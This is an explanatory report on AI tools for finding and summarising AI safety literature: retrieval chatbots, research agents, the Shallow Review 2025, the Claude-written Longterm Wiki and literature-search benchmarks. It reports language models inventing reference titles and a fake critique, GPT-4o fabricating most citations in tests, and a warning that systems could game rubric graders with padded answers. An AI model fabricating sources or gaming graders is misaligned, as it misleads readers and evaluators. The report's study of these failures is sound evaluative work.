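The project's future is uncertain. In an undated appeal, *Keep Stampy Alive*, Stampy's AI Safety Info wrote that "Stampy is about to die" and that it had cut its spending from about $12,000 a month to $6,000. The appeal had raised $395 of its $40,000 goal, enough for about two days at the lower rate. The team still promised an improved chatbot that would satisfy the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded.

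Volunteers still run the website, but a chatbot can stay online for years after people stop updating its documents. The chatbot may search a newer copy of the dataset than the outdated public one, but users cannot assume it does.

### From a question to an answer

AlignmentSearch and Stampy both use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the builders run one part of the process in advance and the other part runs for each question.

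The software collects the documents and splits them into passages. AlignmentSearch used passages of about 220 tokens, with a little extra text around each. Small passages let the software find the exact paragraph that deals with a question, but they also separate a claim from conditions stated a page later.

The students added the author and title to each passage before the software computed its embedding. A user could then ask for a particular researcher's view of interpretability and find relevant passages whose original text did not contain the researcher's name. Processing 1.2 gigabytes of text cost the students about $50.

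The software must embed the question with the same model it used for the passages, because the numbers in an embedding mean different things in different models.

**Ranking.** The software scores each passage *p* by its cosine similarity to the question *q*. Many embedding models return lists that already have length 1, so the software only has to multiply the matching numbers and add the results:

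score(*q*, *p*) = *q*₁*p*₁ + *q*₂*p*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*p*ₙ

The search system sorts the passages by score and keeps the top few. Large databases often save time by comparing the question with only some passages, at a small risk of missing a good one.

**Building the prompt.** The software puts the top passages into a prompt with the question and instructions on how to cite them. It may add part of the earlier conversation. AlignmentSearch included only the user's last four questions and its own latest answer, because the passages left little room for more.

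The model writes an answer and marks which passage supports each statement. The software then turns each mark into a link using the web address it stored with that passage, which makes fabricated references less likely. The model can still cite a real passage for a statement that the passage does not support.

### How the process can lose a caveat

The invented paper by Ilves and Okonjo shows how an answer can mislead even when every step works as designed. Suppose a user asks, "Can software tell when a chatbot is flattering someone?" The software has split the paper into passages and keeps the two with the highest scores.

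| Passage | What it contains | Score | Used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | The detector caught four in five flattering answers | 0.82 | Yes |
| Discussion | Companies could run the detector before releasing a chatbot | 0.79 | Yes |
| Methods | All test items were single questions in English, put to two small models | 0.41 | No |

The model might answer, "Yes. A detector catches four in five flattering answers, and companies can run it before release." Both claims match the passages, and both links lead to the right paper. But a company might rely on the detector for long conversations in Spanish, which Ilves and Okonjo never tested. The methods passage scored low because it mentions neither flattery nor detection, so the test conditions were missing from the model's prompt, and even a faithful summary would have overgeneralized.

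Keeping three passages would solve the problem in this example, but not in a large collection. If 300 passages from other papers scored between 0.41 and 0.79, the methods passage would rank 303rd. Longer passages would keep more conditions next to their claims, but their embeddings would mix several subjects and match a narrow question less well. Builders can also add a summary of the paper to each passage, or fetch the passages before and after each top result. Both take up space in the prompt, and neither guarantees that the prompt will include the right caveat.

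This process handles some questions badly, however well it ranks passages. The survey respondents wanted to know what people had already done and who was working on what, and ten passages cannot answer that for a literature of thousands of papers. The model may still write a confident overview, and a reader would have no way to see that it was based on only ten passages.

The wording of the question can also make the search return the wrong passages. The students considered a remedy called HyDE (hypothetical document embeddings), in which the model first writes an imaginary answer and the software then searches for passages similar to it. This can produce better matches because an imaginary answer often sounds more like a research paper than a question does. But if the imaginary answer is wrong, it can draw the search toward the wrong papers.

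### How research agents differ

A chatbot like Stampy searches once and then writes its answer, while a research agent decides after each search what to do next. ArthurB's request that the model write its own search queries was a small step toward such an agent. The April 2023 slides also listed ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions such as searches.

Given the question about flattery, an agent might work like this:

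1. It searches for "detecting flattery in chatbots" and finds the paper by Ilves and Okonjo.
2. It opens the whole paper and reads that the tests covered only single questions in English.
3. It sees the word "sycophancy" in the paper's discussion of earlier work and searches again with that term.
4. It looks up papers in the reference list, and later papers that cite this one. One of them tests the detector on long conversations.
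5. It compares the results and writes a report with links.

The agent may find the caveat that the ranking left out if it reads the whole paper. It can also change its search terms to find work that uses different vocabulary, which one survey respondent had wanted. If it searches the web, it can find papers published after a fixed collection was last updated.

The agent's extra steps introduce new errors, however. The agent chooses when to stop searching, and a report based on six papers can look as complete as one based on sixty. A poor first search can also skew later ones. If the agent decides early that a detector solves the problem, it may search for more detectors and never look for studies in which they failed.

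An agent can still overgeneralize a finding after reading the caveat. An agent that reads many papers usually has to condense them into notes because its prompt has limited space. If the words "in English" are missing from the notes, they will be missing from the final report too. The agent may also cite a paper it knows only from a search result or another paper's description, which is also a common way for people to misattribute claims.

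Following citations can miss blog posts, as it did for Corm's database, and very new papers that nobody has cited yet. Searching the web brings in too many unsuitable sources, including jokes, outdated pages and text written to manipulate AI systems.

Small errors can add up over a long search. If an agent takes ten steps and has a 95% chance of getting each one right, it has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of getting all ten right. Real agents do better when they notice and correct mistakes, and worse when one mistake causes the next. The calculation assumes independent steps, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't estimate any actual agent's reliability.

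Agents also make answers harder to check. A reader can compare a short answer with the few passages it is based on in minutes. An agent's report that draws on forty papers may take days to check in full, and most readers will check only the claims they plan to use.

### What general assistants do now

In 2023, the builders of alignment chatbots had to explain why anyone should use their tools instead of a general product. The McGill students described theirs as a specialized version of Bing that was better at finding passages on alignment. A commenter on ArthurB's post predicted that GPT-4, with the largest available prompt and no customization, would beat any specialized tool.

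General assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can now search the web, open pages, link to their sources and explain them at whatever level a user requests. All three also have a research agent mode that produces a long report. They therefore do most of what the 2023 chatbots were built to do.

| Job | Stampy at its 2023 launch | A general assistant with search in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding sources | One search of a selected collection | Repeated web searches, often including full papers |
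| Covering new work | Articles that the volunteers' software had fetched | Pages that the search service can reach |
| Matching the reader's level | Three settings | Any level the reader describes |
| Using the reader's own documents | Readers could suggest additions to the collection | Readers can upload files |
| Offering answers that people have edited | Suggested questions with human-written answers | Only if the search finds such a page |

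In the comments on Stampy's launch post, a reader asked whether other tools had replaced it. Another comment pointed to an experiment with NotebookLM, a Google product that answers questions from documents the user selects. Someone with a good list of alignment papers can use such a product to get much of what Stampy offered without programming.

The table compares features and does not show which tool gives more accurate answers. None of the 2023 builders published a controlled comparison, and the commenter who predicted that GPT-4 would do best did not test that prediction. Later benchmarks have measured literature tools under common rules, mostly on general science.

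A specialized chatbot still has the advantage that its builders can publish a list of its sources. A reader who notices that a blog or research group is missing can ask the volunteers to add it. A web assistant's sources depend on how a search service ranks pages that day, so people who ask the same question a week apart may get answers from different papers. An assistant connected to a fixed collection, or to a large index such as Scry, can combine flexible searching with a known set of sources, but the user still needs to check when the collection or index was last updated.

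## Reviews of the alignment field made with language models

People can check a published review before anyone reads it, unlike a chatbot's answer, but any error they miss reaches every reader. Two recent overviews of AI safety divided the work between people and models very differently. For the Shallow Review of 2025, people chose the works and wrote the descriptions, and models helped with the sorting. For Longterm Wiki, Claude wrote the pages, and a smaller Claude model checked claims against their sources.

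### How the Shallow Review team sorted thousands of links

The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers the year to 30 November 2025. Arb Research, a research consultancy, produced it with funding from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. The review is organized by research agenda, meaning a line of work that may span several papers and organizations. A typical entry describes an agenda and lists some of its researchers, critics, funders and outputs. The team members warn that they specialize in almost none of these agendas and spent only about two hours on each entry. The review has around 70 agendas and 800 links, so in those two hours they had to cover about eleven works on average, along with the rest of the entry.

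The team first collected links and drafted a list of agendas by hand, basing the list on the previous year's. When they had about 300 links, they decided to build software to help. They gave language models one simple task at a time and watched the results closely, according to *Methodology*.

| Step | Software and models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | A scraper gathered links, and a model crawled some of the pages | The team collected links all year and added many more later |
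| Filtering | A model removed links that seemed irrelevant | The team went through all the links that remained |
| Sorting | A model assigned links to agendas | The team sorted the links again |
| Listing the agendas | A model tried to revise the list to fit the papers | The team judged the result poor and revised the list themselves |
| Preparing the text | A model extracted details about the works, and software did the final formatting | The team wrote the entries |

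Models had much less freedom here than in Corm's database, where Claude judged which papers were relevant and also wrote the summaries.

The manual pass could catch irrelevant links that the filter kept, but not relevant ones that it removed. The team says it filtered conservatively, which presumably means that the model removed only clearly irrelevant links. Even so, if the scrape contained 800 relevant works and the filter wrongly removed 3% of them, the review would lose 24 works unless someone added them by hand.

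The team gives two sets of figures for the scrape. In one passage, it scraped more than 2,000 links and about 700 made it into the review. In another, it scraped more than 3,000 and the review has about 800. The published data contain 3,300 candidates. The first pair suggests that about 35% of the links were kept and the second about 27%. The team does not explain the difference, but the smaller figures may come from an earlier stage. Neither percentage measures how well the filter worked, because the final list also includes works that people added themselves.

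The 2023 review had about 200 links and the 2024 review about 300. The team says the number then jumped to 800 because they searched harder and the field grew. They estimate that the field grew around 20% a year, which would have raised 300 links only to 360, so most of the increase seems to come from the search. The software probably helped, but the team also did more work by hand, and the figures don't show how much each contributed.

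### What the software missed

The team found that machine scrapes "miss lots of things" and that the model also made systematic omissions when filtering and sorting. They mention "LLM laziness", a complaint among heavy users that models do only part of a long task, and say they know of no proper study of it.

Systematic omissions do more damage than random ones. If a model skipped one paper in ten at random, every agenda would lose about a tenth of its papers. If it skipped papers that use unfamiliar terms, a small agenda with its own vocabulary could disappear while the large ones remained complete. The team does not report which kinds of work the software missed or how many works people recovered, so its account is good evidence that omissions occurred but not of how common they were.

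Critiques were especially hard to collect. The team looked for them through links between LessWrong posts, Google Scholar's lists of citing papers, manual searches and Ahrefs, a commercial tool that finds links to a web page. They still expect their coverage to be "severely lacking", partly because technical critiques are rare. An agenda listed without critiques may therefore still have drawn objections.

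### Why the model's list of agendas may have failed

The team tried to organize the field with software. They asked a model to revise the list of agendas by working up from the papers, and they also used automated clustering. They describe both results as not very good but give no examples.

The team's idea of an agenda suggests one explanation, which is that papers may belong together because of who leads the work and who collaborates, as well as because they share methods or aims. Anthropic's research on circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular computation, is a coherent program, while "iterative alignment", which means repeatedly adjusting a model's outputs, is enormous and has no leader. Abstracts contain much about a paper's subject but little about these relationships. Kirchner and colleagues' 2022 clustering also put each article in exactly one group, whereas the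 Shallow Review can list a work under several agendas.

Some choices also depend on what the reader needs. In 2025 the team replaced its top-level division between "control" and "understanding" with one between black-box work, which studies a model's behavior from outside, and white-box work, which studies its internals. The papers could support either division. This was one team's experience with 2025 models, and newer models might do better.

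### Who read the draft

Ten friends of the team who work in AI safety reviewed a draft of about 80 pages. After editing and formatting it, the team asked 50 technical researchers for a quick review of the parts they knew best. The team does not report how many replied, but the acknowledgments name 34 people, "and others", for helpful comments. For most of the agendas that seemed inactive or had no public output that year, the team also asked people involved whether it had missed anything.

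Few surveys get so many expert readers before publication. But specialists doing a quick review are more likely to notice a misleading description or a missing paper than a wrong title in a long list, because most readers would assume that someone had copied the titles correctly.

### The invented titles

One entry covers the "neglected approaches" agenda of AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research. The company's researchers look for overlooked ideas, especially ones with a "negative alignment tax". An alignment tax is any loss that comes from making a system safer, such as reduced ability or extra expense. With a negative tax, making the system safer would also make it more capable.

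A commenter reported that all three outputs listed for this agenda had invented titles, although each link led to a real work. The commenter apparently belonged to the AE Studio group, since they called the real papers "our actual outputs".

The titles in the review were:

- "Learning Representations of Alignment"
- "Engineering Alignment: A Practical Framework for Prototyping 'Negative Tax' Solutions"
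- "Self-Correction in Thought-Attractors: A Nudge Towards Alignment"

The commenter gave these titles for the group's actual work in the period:

- "Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap"
- "Momentum Point-Perplexity Mechanics in Large Language Models"
- "Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing"

The entry also listed a critique, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", which did not seem to exist. Its address contained the words "slug" and "example-critique", and the commenter took it for a placeholder that a language model had written. ("Slug" is web developers' term for the readable part of an address.)

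The three outputs are altered references, since the works exist under other titles. The critique is a fabricated reference. It could do more harm, because the links for the three outputs lead to real papers, while a reader who only skimmed the entry would believe that someone had published an attack on the group's work.

The invented titles, one of which includes the phrase "negative tax", sound more like the review's description of the agenda than like the papers. A model that had the description but not the text of the papers could easily have written them, while few people would guess a title about momentum and perplexity. The critique may have a similar origin, if the software asked for one and the model filled in the field instead of leaving it blank. These are guesses, because the team has not publicly explained which step failed.

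A program that checks for broken links would have caught the critique but not the three papers. Catching all four would have required opening each link and comparing the titles, which software can also do easily. The acknowledgments do not name any of the five people listed in the AE Studio entry, so perhaps nobody who knew the papers' real titles saw that entry before publication, though the unnamed "others" could include someone who did.

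### The correction and the question it left open

The team promised at the top of the review to edit in corrections that readers left in the comments. The entry now lists the three real titles and no critique. The review's separate website had the same corrected list by February 2026, under *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*. The team does not appear to have replied to the comment.

The commenter also wondered how many other sections had the same problem, and the correction does not include an answer. Another reader asked how much AI had helped write the post. A team member replied that "the review was written entirely by us" and pointed to the list of specific ways the team had used language models.

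That statement can be true of the descriptions without covering the references. *Methodology* lists extracting details about each work, such as its title, among the models' tasks. But readers told that people wrote the whole review would probably expect people to have written or checked the titles too. A clearer statement would have covered the prose and the references separately.

The corrected review still contains smaller inconsistencies. Its list of "red-teaming" work, in which researchers attack a model to find its faults, includes the same announcement of an auditing tool twice. That list also names Trenton Bricken as first author of "Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents", while the entry under interpretability names Sam Marks. The two entries may refer to different versions of the work, and people make such mistakes without a model too. Still, the inconsistencies suggest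 that nobody compared every reference across the review.

### Longterm Wiki

Ozzie Gooen and the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a nonprofit that works on forecasting and numerical estimates, built the Shallow Review's website. QURI also made Longterm Wiki, which covers AI safety, organizations in the effective altruism movement and other subjects that interest longtermists, who hold that improving the distant future is a moral priority.

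Claude wrote the whole wiki, mostly through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The builder called the project early and experimental and warned that pages might move and terms might be inconsistent. A basic page cost about $3 to $6 and a better one perhaps $10 to $30. At those prices, basic pages on all 70 agendas in the Shallow Review would cost about $210 to $420. The Shallow Review team spent about 140 hours on the entries alone. No one has tested whether the wiki's pages or the Shallow Review's entries are more accurate or useful.

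Every page has an importance rating, and the wiki contains many diagrams, numerical models, percentages and letter grades. Claude estimated many of the percentages and grades, and the builder cautioned that any without a citation might well be Claude's guess. A grade looks like the result of an assessment, but a reader cannot tell from it whether there is evidence behind it.

The wiki's builder wanted it to represent roughly the median opinion among longtermists and effective altruists. That could help someone who wants to know what this community thinks, but the wiki is a poor basis for judging how much the wider field agrees.

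The builder suggested that people could also ask their own language model to summarize the relevant parts of the wiki. This puts two models between the reader and the research, so errors can add up as they do over the steps of a research agent. The reader's model could summarize the wiki accurately and still repeat Claude's errors.

### What the automatic checks found

QURI added software that compares the wiki's records with outside sources. A record can be a single fact about an organization or a citation in a page. For example, the software confirmed that a program at the Horizon Institute for Public Service had a cohort of 27 people, but could not verify an $11.8 million grant to the same organization.

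Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* listed results for 12,194 records on 9 April 2026. By 22 May, the total had fallen to 10,239.

| Result | 9 April 2026 | 22 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 8,564 (70%) | 7,562 (74%) |
| Had issues | 2,443 (20%) | 1,363 (13%) |
| Could not be verified | 1,187 (10%) | 1,314 (13%) |
| Contradicted by a source | 381 | 141 |
| Outdated | 22 | 28 |
| Dead links | 38 | 265 |
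| "Accuracy rate" | 96% | 98% |

The first three rows add up to the total. The contradicted and outdated records are presumably among those with issues, and the dead links are among those the software could not verify.

The "accuracy rate" is much higher than the share of confirmed records because of how the site calculates it:

accuracy rate = confirmed / (confirmed + contradicted + outdated)

For April this gives 8,564 / (8,564 + 381 + 22), or 96%. The formula leaves out records that the software could not verify and records with lesser faults, which together made up 3,227 of April's 12,194 records, more than a quarter.

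Even a lesser fault can matter, as with a footnote in Longterm Wiki's page *Reducing Hallucinations in AI-Generated Wiki Content*. The page claimed that GPT-4 hallucinated, or made things up, about 3% of the time in recent benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, checked the claim against its source on 3 April 2026. The source contained no such figure for GPT-4, only OpenAI's statement that the model was 40% more likely than its predecessor to give factual answers.

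The wiki also gave a range of 3% to 27% for chatbots that summarize documents, and presented it as a general fact. In the source, that range is one estimate by Vectara, an AI startup.

Haiku explained both problems and rated the claim "partial" with 85% confidence. The explanation is useful because a reader can compare it with the source. But the formula leaves out partial ratings, so the citation had no effect on the accuracy rate even though it does not support the claim's main number.

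Between April and May, the number of contradicted records fell by 240. QURI had marked such records as needing an immediate fix, so repairs may account for some of the drop. However, the total also fell by 1,955 and the number of confirmed records by 1,002, so some of the contradicted records may have disappeared from the collection. The May page gives a total of 10,239 but lists 14,217 results below it, an unexplained difference that makes the two dates harder to compare.

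A notice on the site gives May 2026 as the end of active maintenance. The number of dead links had already risen from 38 to 265 in six weeks, though a change in how the software labels them could explain part of the rise. Facts such as an organization's revenue also go out of date each year. The accuracy rate will not reflect these changes unless someone reruns the checks.

### How far these cases can reveal error rates

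Nobody has published an independent check of either project. The AE Studio comment identified three altered references among about 800 links, or 0.4%, and one invented critique. These counts are minimums because they include only the errors one reader reported. Members of a small group will notice a false title when they look up their own work, but nobody has the same reason to check the list for a large agenda with no leader. Published papers also contain invented references, but their error rates are easier to interpret because audits start from a known number of references.

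The four false references were all in one entry, so a check of individual links chosen at random would be inefficient. It would be better to choose whole entries and check everything in them. Suppose that 3 of the 70 entries had such a problem and someone checked 20 entries at random. The chance of finding at least one faulty entry would be:

P = 1 − (50/70 × 49/69 × 48/68) ≈ 64%

A reader who checked 20 entries and found no errors still could not rule out a few more faulty ones. It would be easier to check the titles for all 800 links with software, since the team has published its data and code.

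The wiki's totals cover far more items, but their meaning depends on how often Haiku is right. Consider two imaginary collections of 10,000 records:

- In the first, sources support 8,000 records. The checker confirms 90% of these and wrongly confirms 10% of the others, for 7,400 confirmed records.
- In the second, sources support only 7,000. The checker confirms 95% of these and wrongly confirms 25% of the others, which again makes 7,400.

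Both collections would have 74% of their records marked as confirmed, as the wiki did in May, but about 3% of those would be wrong in the first collection and about 10% in the second. To learn which case is closer to the truth, a person would have to check a random sample of the confirmed records against their sources.

The results also mix claims that are easy to check with claims that are hard to check. A program can match the size of a cohort to a number on a web page, but judging whether a page fairly describes the evidence for an alignment method is much harder, because the answer may depend on several papers and the conditions of each experiment. The software also cannot check guesses that have no source, such as Claude's uncited percentages and grades.

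The Shallow Review team caught mistakes that took knowledge of the field to notice. They found works that the software had omitted, moved works to better agendas and rejected a poor list of agendas. But they missed false titles that anyone could have caught by opening the links. An automatic comparison of each reference with its source, like the one QURI ran on its wiki, would probably have flagged those titles, but it would not have improved the list of agendas.

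## Benchmark tests of literature search and synthesis

The builders of the alignment chatbots published no scores. The scores below are for similar tools, tested in fields such as computer science and biomedicine rather than on alignment writing. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Washington did much of the testing and also built several of the tools.

### How researchers build a literature benchmark

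*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes ScholarQABench, a benchmark of 2,967 new questions in computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine. Experts wrote the questions so that most would take several papers to answer.

The language model GPT-4o-turbo grades answers to 100 computer science questions. Each question has a rubric, which lists the points a good answer should contain. One expert wrote each question, and two others searched the web for the points and supporting quotes. They marked each point as essential or merely useful, and the average rubric has 4.4 points. The points count for 60% of the score, and general qualities such as length, expertise and citations count for the other 40%.

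For another 108 questions, doctoral students and more senior scientists wrote full answers with citations. They could use ordinary search engines but no language models, and each question and answer took them 56 minutes on average. The remaining 2,759 questions have no reference answers because experts' time was too expensive, so they test only citations.

Scores depend partly on who writes the rubric. For ten computer science questions, two experts each wrote a rubric, and the researchers graded the same four answers with both. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The correlation fell to 0.60 when the general qualities were excluded. Two experts can therefore disagree noticeably about which answer has the better content, even in an established field.

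### Recall and citation support

Tests of paper search measure recall, the share of all relevant works that a tool finds. For written answers, researchers also need to know whether the sources support the sentences. Asai and colleagues use two measures:

citation recall = statements that their citations support / statements that need a citation

citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

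Their version of citation precision also takes into account whether a citation is necessary, or whether the others would be enough without it. They combine the two measures into one score, called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a reader asks a tool how to detect flattery in chatbots, and experts know of 12 relevant papers. The tool's answer makes five statements that need a source and cites six different papers.

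| Statement | Papers cited | Papers that support it |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery is common in chatbots | 2 | 2 |
| A model's internal activity can reveal flattery | 1 | 1 |
| Larger models flatter more | 1 (Ilves and Okonjo) | 0 |
| Training on people's ratings can encourage flattery | 2 | 1 |
| Users rarely notice flattery | 0 | 0 |

Citations support three of the five statements, so citation recall is 60%. Four of the six citations support their statement, so citation precision is 67%, and F1 is 63%. Ilves and Okonjo's invented paper is relevant to the question even though the tool cites it for the wrong claim. If the other paper that doesn't support its statement is off topic, the tool has found five of the 12 relevant papers, a paper recall of 42%.

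If the tool had left out the third and fifth statements and the off-topic paper, citation recall and citation precision would both have risen to 100%. But only four of the 12 papers would have remained, so recall would have fallen to 33%. A short, cautious answer can get perfect citation scores while missing most of the literature.

### OpenScholar and the invented references

Asai and colleagues built ScholarQABench to test OpenScholar, their tool for answering questions from 45 million open-access papers. OpenScholar uses retrieval-augmented generation with several extra steps. A second model reranks the passages from the first search. The language model then drafts an answer, writes up to three comments on the draft, and searches again if a comment points to missing material. Finally, it checks that claims have citations.

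The researchers tested OpenScholar with a small model they had trained, OpenScholar-8B, and with OpenAI's GPT-4o. For comparison, they had models answer without search and list the titles of their sources, then checked whether those papers existed.

In computer science, GPT-4o invented 79% of its references, or about 4.5 of the 5.7 in an average answer. In biomedicine it invented 95%. Two versions of Llama 3.1, Meta's openly available model, invented between 78% and 98%. The paper's abstract and the University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026) both put GPT-4o's rate at 78–90%, but the detailed result for biomedicine is above that range. Judging by their abstracts, most of the real papers that these models cited did not support the claims they were cited for.

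OpenScholar-8B, which cites retrieved passages, invented no references in either field. It did less well on citation support, with a citation F1 between 43 and 57 out of 100 on the four sets of questions that need several papers. Asai and colleagues think these scores may be too low, because their test checks one sentence at a time and a citation in the next sentence often covers both.

The content of the answers improved less. On the 100 computer science questions, GPT-4o scored 45.0 alone, 52.4 with ordinary retrieval and 57.7 with OpenScholar's extra steps. Ordinary retrieval accounted for more than half of the gain.

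Reranking mattered most for citations. Without it, OpenScholar-8B's citation F1 on these questions fell from 47.9 to 28.2. Adding more passages helped less reliably. A small Llama model gave better answers with ten passages than with five, but its answers got worse with more than ten. The larger Llama model and OpenScholar-8B handled long inputs better. Adding passages to recover a lost caveat could therefore make the answer worse overall in a chatbot that runs on a small model.

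### How experts rated the answers

Sixteen scientists compared the systems' answers with the 108 answers that experts had written. Twelve of the scientists had also written answers, but nobody rated answers to their own questions.

| System | Preferred the system's answer | Tie | Preferred the human answer | Rated the system's answer useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search | 32% | 14% | 54% | 70% |
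| OpenScholar-8B | 51% | 12% | 37% | 72% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70% | 7% | 23% | 80% |

The scientists mainly liked how much OpenScholar's answers covered. These answers were at least twice as long as the human ones, which could have influenced the ratings. To check, Asai and colleagues used GPT-4o to shorten 50 OpenScholar answers to about the length of the human ones. The scientists preferred the short version or called a tie in 75% of cases, compared with 77% for the full versions, so length alone does not explain the result.

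The ratings are weaker evidence of accuracy. Scientists spent about five minutes on each comparison, too little time to open many of the cited papers. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that the raters may have judged the quality of the writing more than the facts or citations. GPT-4o's rating supports this concern. The scientists found 70% of its answers useful, almost as many as for OpenScholar-8B, even though most of GPT-4o's references did not exist.

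The ratings also suggest that people judge coverage by comparison. On a five-point scale, the human answers scored about 4.3 for coverage when raters saw them beside GPT-4o's answers, but about 3.5 beside those of OpenScholar with GPT-4o. The gap may exist because different raters handled the two comparisons, or because an answer looks complete until the reader sees a fuller one. People who use a literature tool usually see only one answer.

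According to Ai2's *Now in Nature*, *Nature* accepted the paper, and the University of Washington gives 4 February 2026 as the publication date. However, the experiments tested models from 2024.

### PaperQA2

These tests compared OpenScholar with other systems, including PaperQA2, an early research agent. Skarlinski and colleagues presented PaperQA2 in the 2024 paper *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*. The first PaperQA could already search again if it had not gathered enough evidence, as *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* explains.

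PaperQA's developers tested it on LitQA, a set of 50 multiple-choice questions. A later version, LitQA2, has 199 questions, each answerable from the full text of one target paper. Software can grade such questions without a language model, which removes one source of error. But Asai and colleagues consider the format too simple, because many real questions require evidence from several papers.

On ScholarQABench's computer science questions, PaperQA2 scored 45.6 for correctness and OpenScholar-8B scored 51.1. PaperQA2 had a slightly higher citation F1 on three of the four multi-paper question sets, but it cost between $0.30 and $2.30 a question, compared with $0.003 for OpenScholar-8B.

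The comparison may be unfair to PaperQA2. Its developers had not released their collection of papers, so Asai and colleagues tested it with papers from their own search and had no access to paywalled ones.

### Paper Finder and the difference between one paper and all of them

A person compiling a review needs a list of papers more than a written answer. *Introducing Ai2 Paper Finder* (2025) describes a tool that builds such a list. The tool rewords the request in several ways, searches several indexes, follows citations in both directions and then searches again, starting from the best papers it has found.

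A language model judges each candidate by splitting the request into conditions and checking them one at a time. For "papers that test flattery detectors on long conversations", it might check whether a paper tests a detector, whether the detector looks for flattery and whether the conversations are long. Ai2's developers found that this improved the results considerably.

Ai2 tested its Paper Finder tool on LitSearch, a set of questions from Princeton University, but had it search several million papers instead of the 64,183 in the original test. The tool found perfectly relevant papers for 89% of the questions. A question could count as a success even if the tool missed many other relevant papers, so this figure does not measure recall.

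*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) later came closer to measuring whether Paper Finder finds all the relevant papers. It tested 57 agents on more than 2,400 problems from scientific work, and five of its eleven problem sets concern the literature. Many of the agents used the same search tools and could see only papers from before a fixed date, which makes their scores easier to compare, but several commercial products used their own search.

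The table gives each specialized tool's score beside that of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, running in a simple loop of reasoning and searching.

| Task | Best specialized tool | GPT-5 with standard tools |
|---|---|---|
| Find a set of computer science papers that fits a request | Paper Finder, 39.7 | 26.4 |
| Find the target paper for a biology question within 30 results | Paper Finder, 90.7 | 82.7 |
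| Write a long, cited answer to a computer science question | Asta Scholar QA, 88.7 | 79.8 |
| Answer a multiple-choice biology question | FutureHouse Falcon, 74.7 | 82.7 |
| Fill in a table comparing given papers | Asta v0, 42.9 | 29.4 |

Paper Finder scored 90.7 when it had to find one paper and 39.7 when it had to find a set. The two tests differ in subject and scoring, so the gap is not an exact measure of how much harder it is to find a set. For most requests in the second test, the score combines estimated recall with a measure that rewards putting the best papers first. Some of the requests came from Paper Finder's users, and the test grew out of the developers' internal checks, which if anything should have favored their tool.

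A newcomer to alignment who wants one good paper on a topic can get by with a tool that usually finds a relevant one. But the Shallow Review needed nearly all the relevant papers, and the best tool tested still did poorly on that kind of task.

The specialized tools were clearly better at finding sets of papers and writing long answers, but GPT-5 with standard tools did better on the biology questions. That test had only 75 questions, and the margin of error on GPT-5's score of 82.7 is almost nine points either way, so the difference could be due to chance. Switching to GPT-5 also lowered the scores of some of Ai2's own specialized tools. Bragg and colleagues suggest that GPT-5's developers may have tuned it to the simple loop, and that specialized designs may lose value if the trend continues.

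OpenScholar-8B scored 58.0 on the long-answer test, which grew out of ScholarQABench's computer science questions, and GPT-5 scored 79.8. About a year before GPT-5's result, scientists had preferred OpenScholar-8B's answers to those of human experts. OpenScholar-8B, a small 2024 model, is much cheaper to run, at less than half a cent an answer. But the tools have improved so quickly that a score can be outdated before a journal publishes it.

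### Newer models

Results for newer models come mostly from narrower tests in medicine. *Benchmarking large language models for extracting biobank-derived insights into health and disease* tested whether models could name the ten most-cited papers that use UK Biobank, a large store of health data. Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each named two of the ten, and GPT-5.2 named none. But both Claude models named 16 of the 20 authors with the most papers.

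A citation database contains the exact answer to the first question, so an assistant with access to one could do much better. The result is a reason to be cautious about relying on a model without a search to identify a field's important papers. But citation counts are only a rough guide to importance.

*Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools for identifying clinically meaningful evidence in cardiology* reports expert ratings of the articles that several tools found on heart disease. The experts considered 90% of ChatGPT-5's articles relevant, but only 20% of those from Scite, another AI search tool. ChatGPT-5's articles were also the most cited, with a median of 130 citations. PubMed, the standard database of medical papers, gave the best results on one topic.

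These percentages measure precision, so a tool could do well with a few famous papers while missing everything recent or obscure.

Neither ScholarQABench's published results nor the AstaBench paper includes models released in 2026. Current assistants may well do better, but GPT-5's uneven effect on Ai2's tools is a reason to test each new combination of model and search software.

### What the scores leave out

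Test builders have to estimate recall or rely on a list compiled by experts. If the experts miss a paper, a tool gets no credit for finding it. ScholarQABench has a further weakness because its experts saw answers from four AI services before they finished their rubrics. They may have added points that these services included, but the answers could not have reminded them of points that every service missed.

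The scores are also a poor measure of judgment. An answer can cite four papers that each support their sentences but omit the paper that changed the field. Scientists who rated OpenScholar complained that some of the papers it cited were outdated or less relevant than more representative work. Paper Finder gives extra weight to recent and highly cited papers in its rankings, which helps with this problem but can rank good papers lower if few people have noticed them.

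Language models grade three of AstaBench's five literature tests, including those for finding sets of papers and writing long answers. In ScholarQABench, GPT-4o-turbo graded answers that GPT-4o had written, and a model may favor writing that resembles its own. Asai and colleagues compared human ratings with those of another grading model, Prometheus, and found that the two often agreed, especially on organization and coverage. But a model that agrees with people about coverage may still fail to recognize false claims.

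A tool can also raise its score by giving a longer answer that is no more helpful. The experts' rubrics often included background and challenges that the question did not strictly require, and language models write such material easily. Asai and colleagues warn that future systems could exploit this by adding whatever the rubrics tend to reward.

### Why the scores may not carry over to alignment

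No public benchmark seems to be dedicated to alignment or AI safety literature. Some of ScholarQABench's computer science questions are about artificial intelligence, but neither it nor AstaBench treats alignment as a separate subject.

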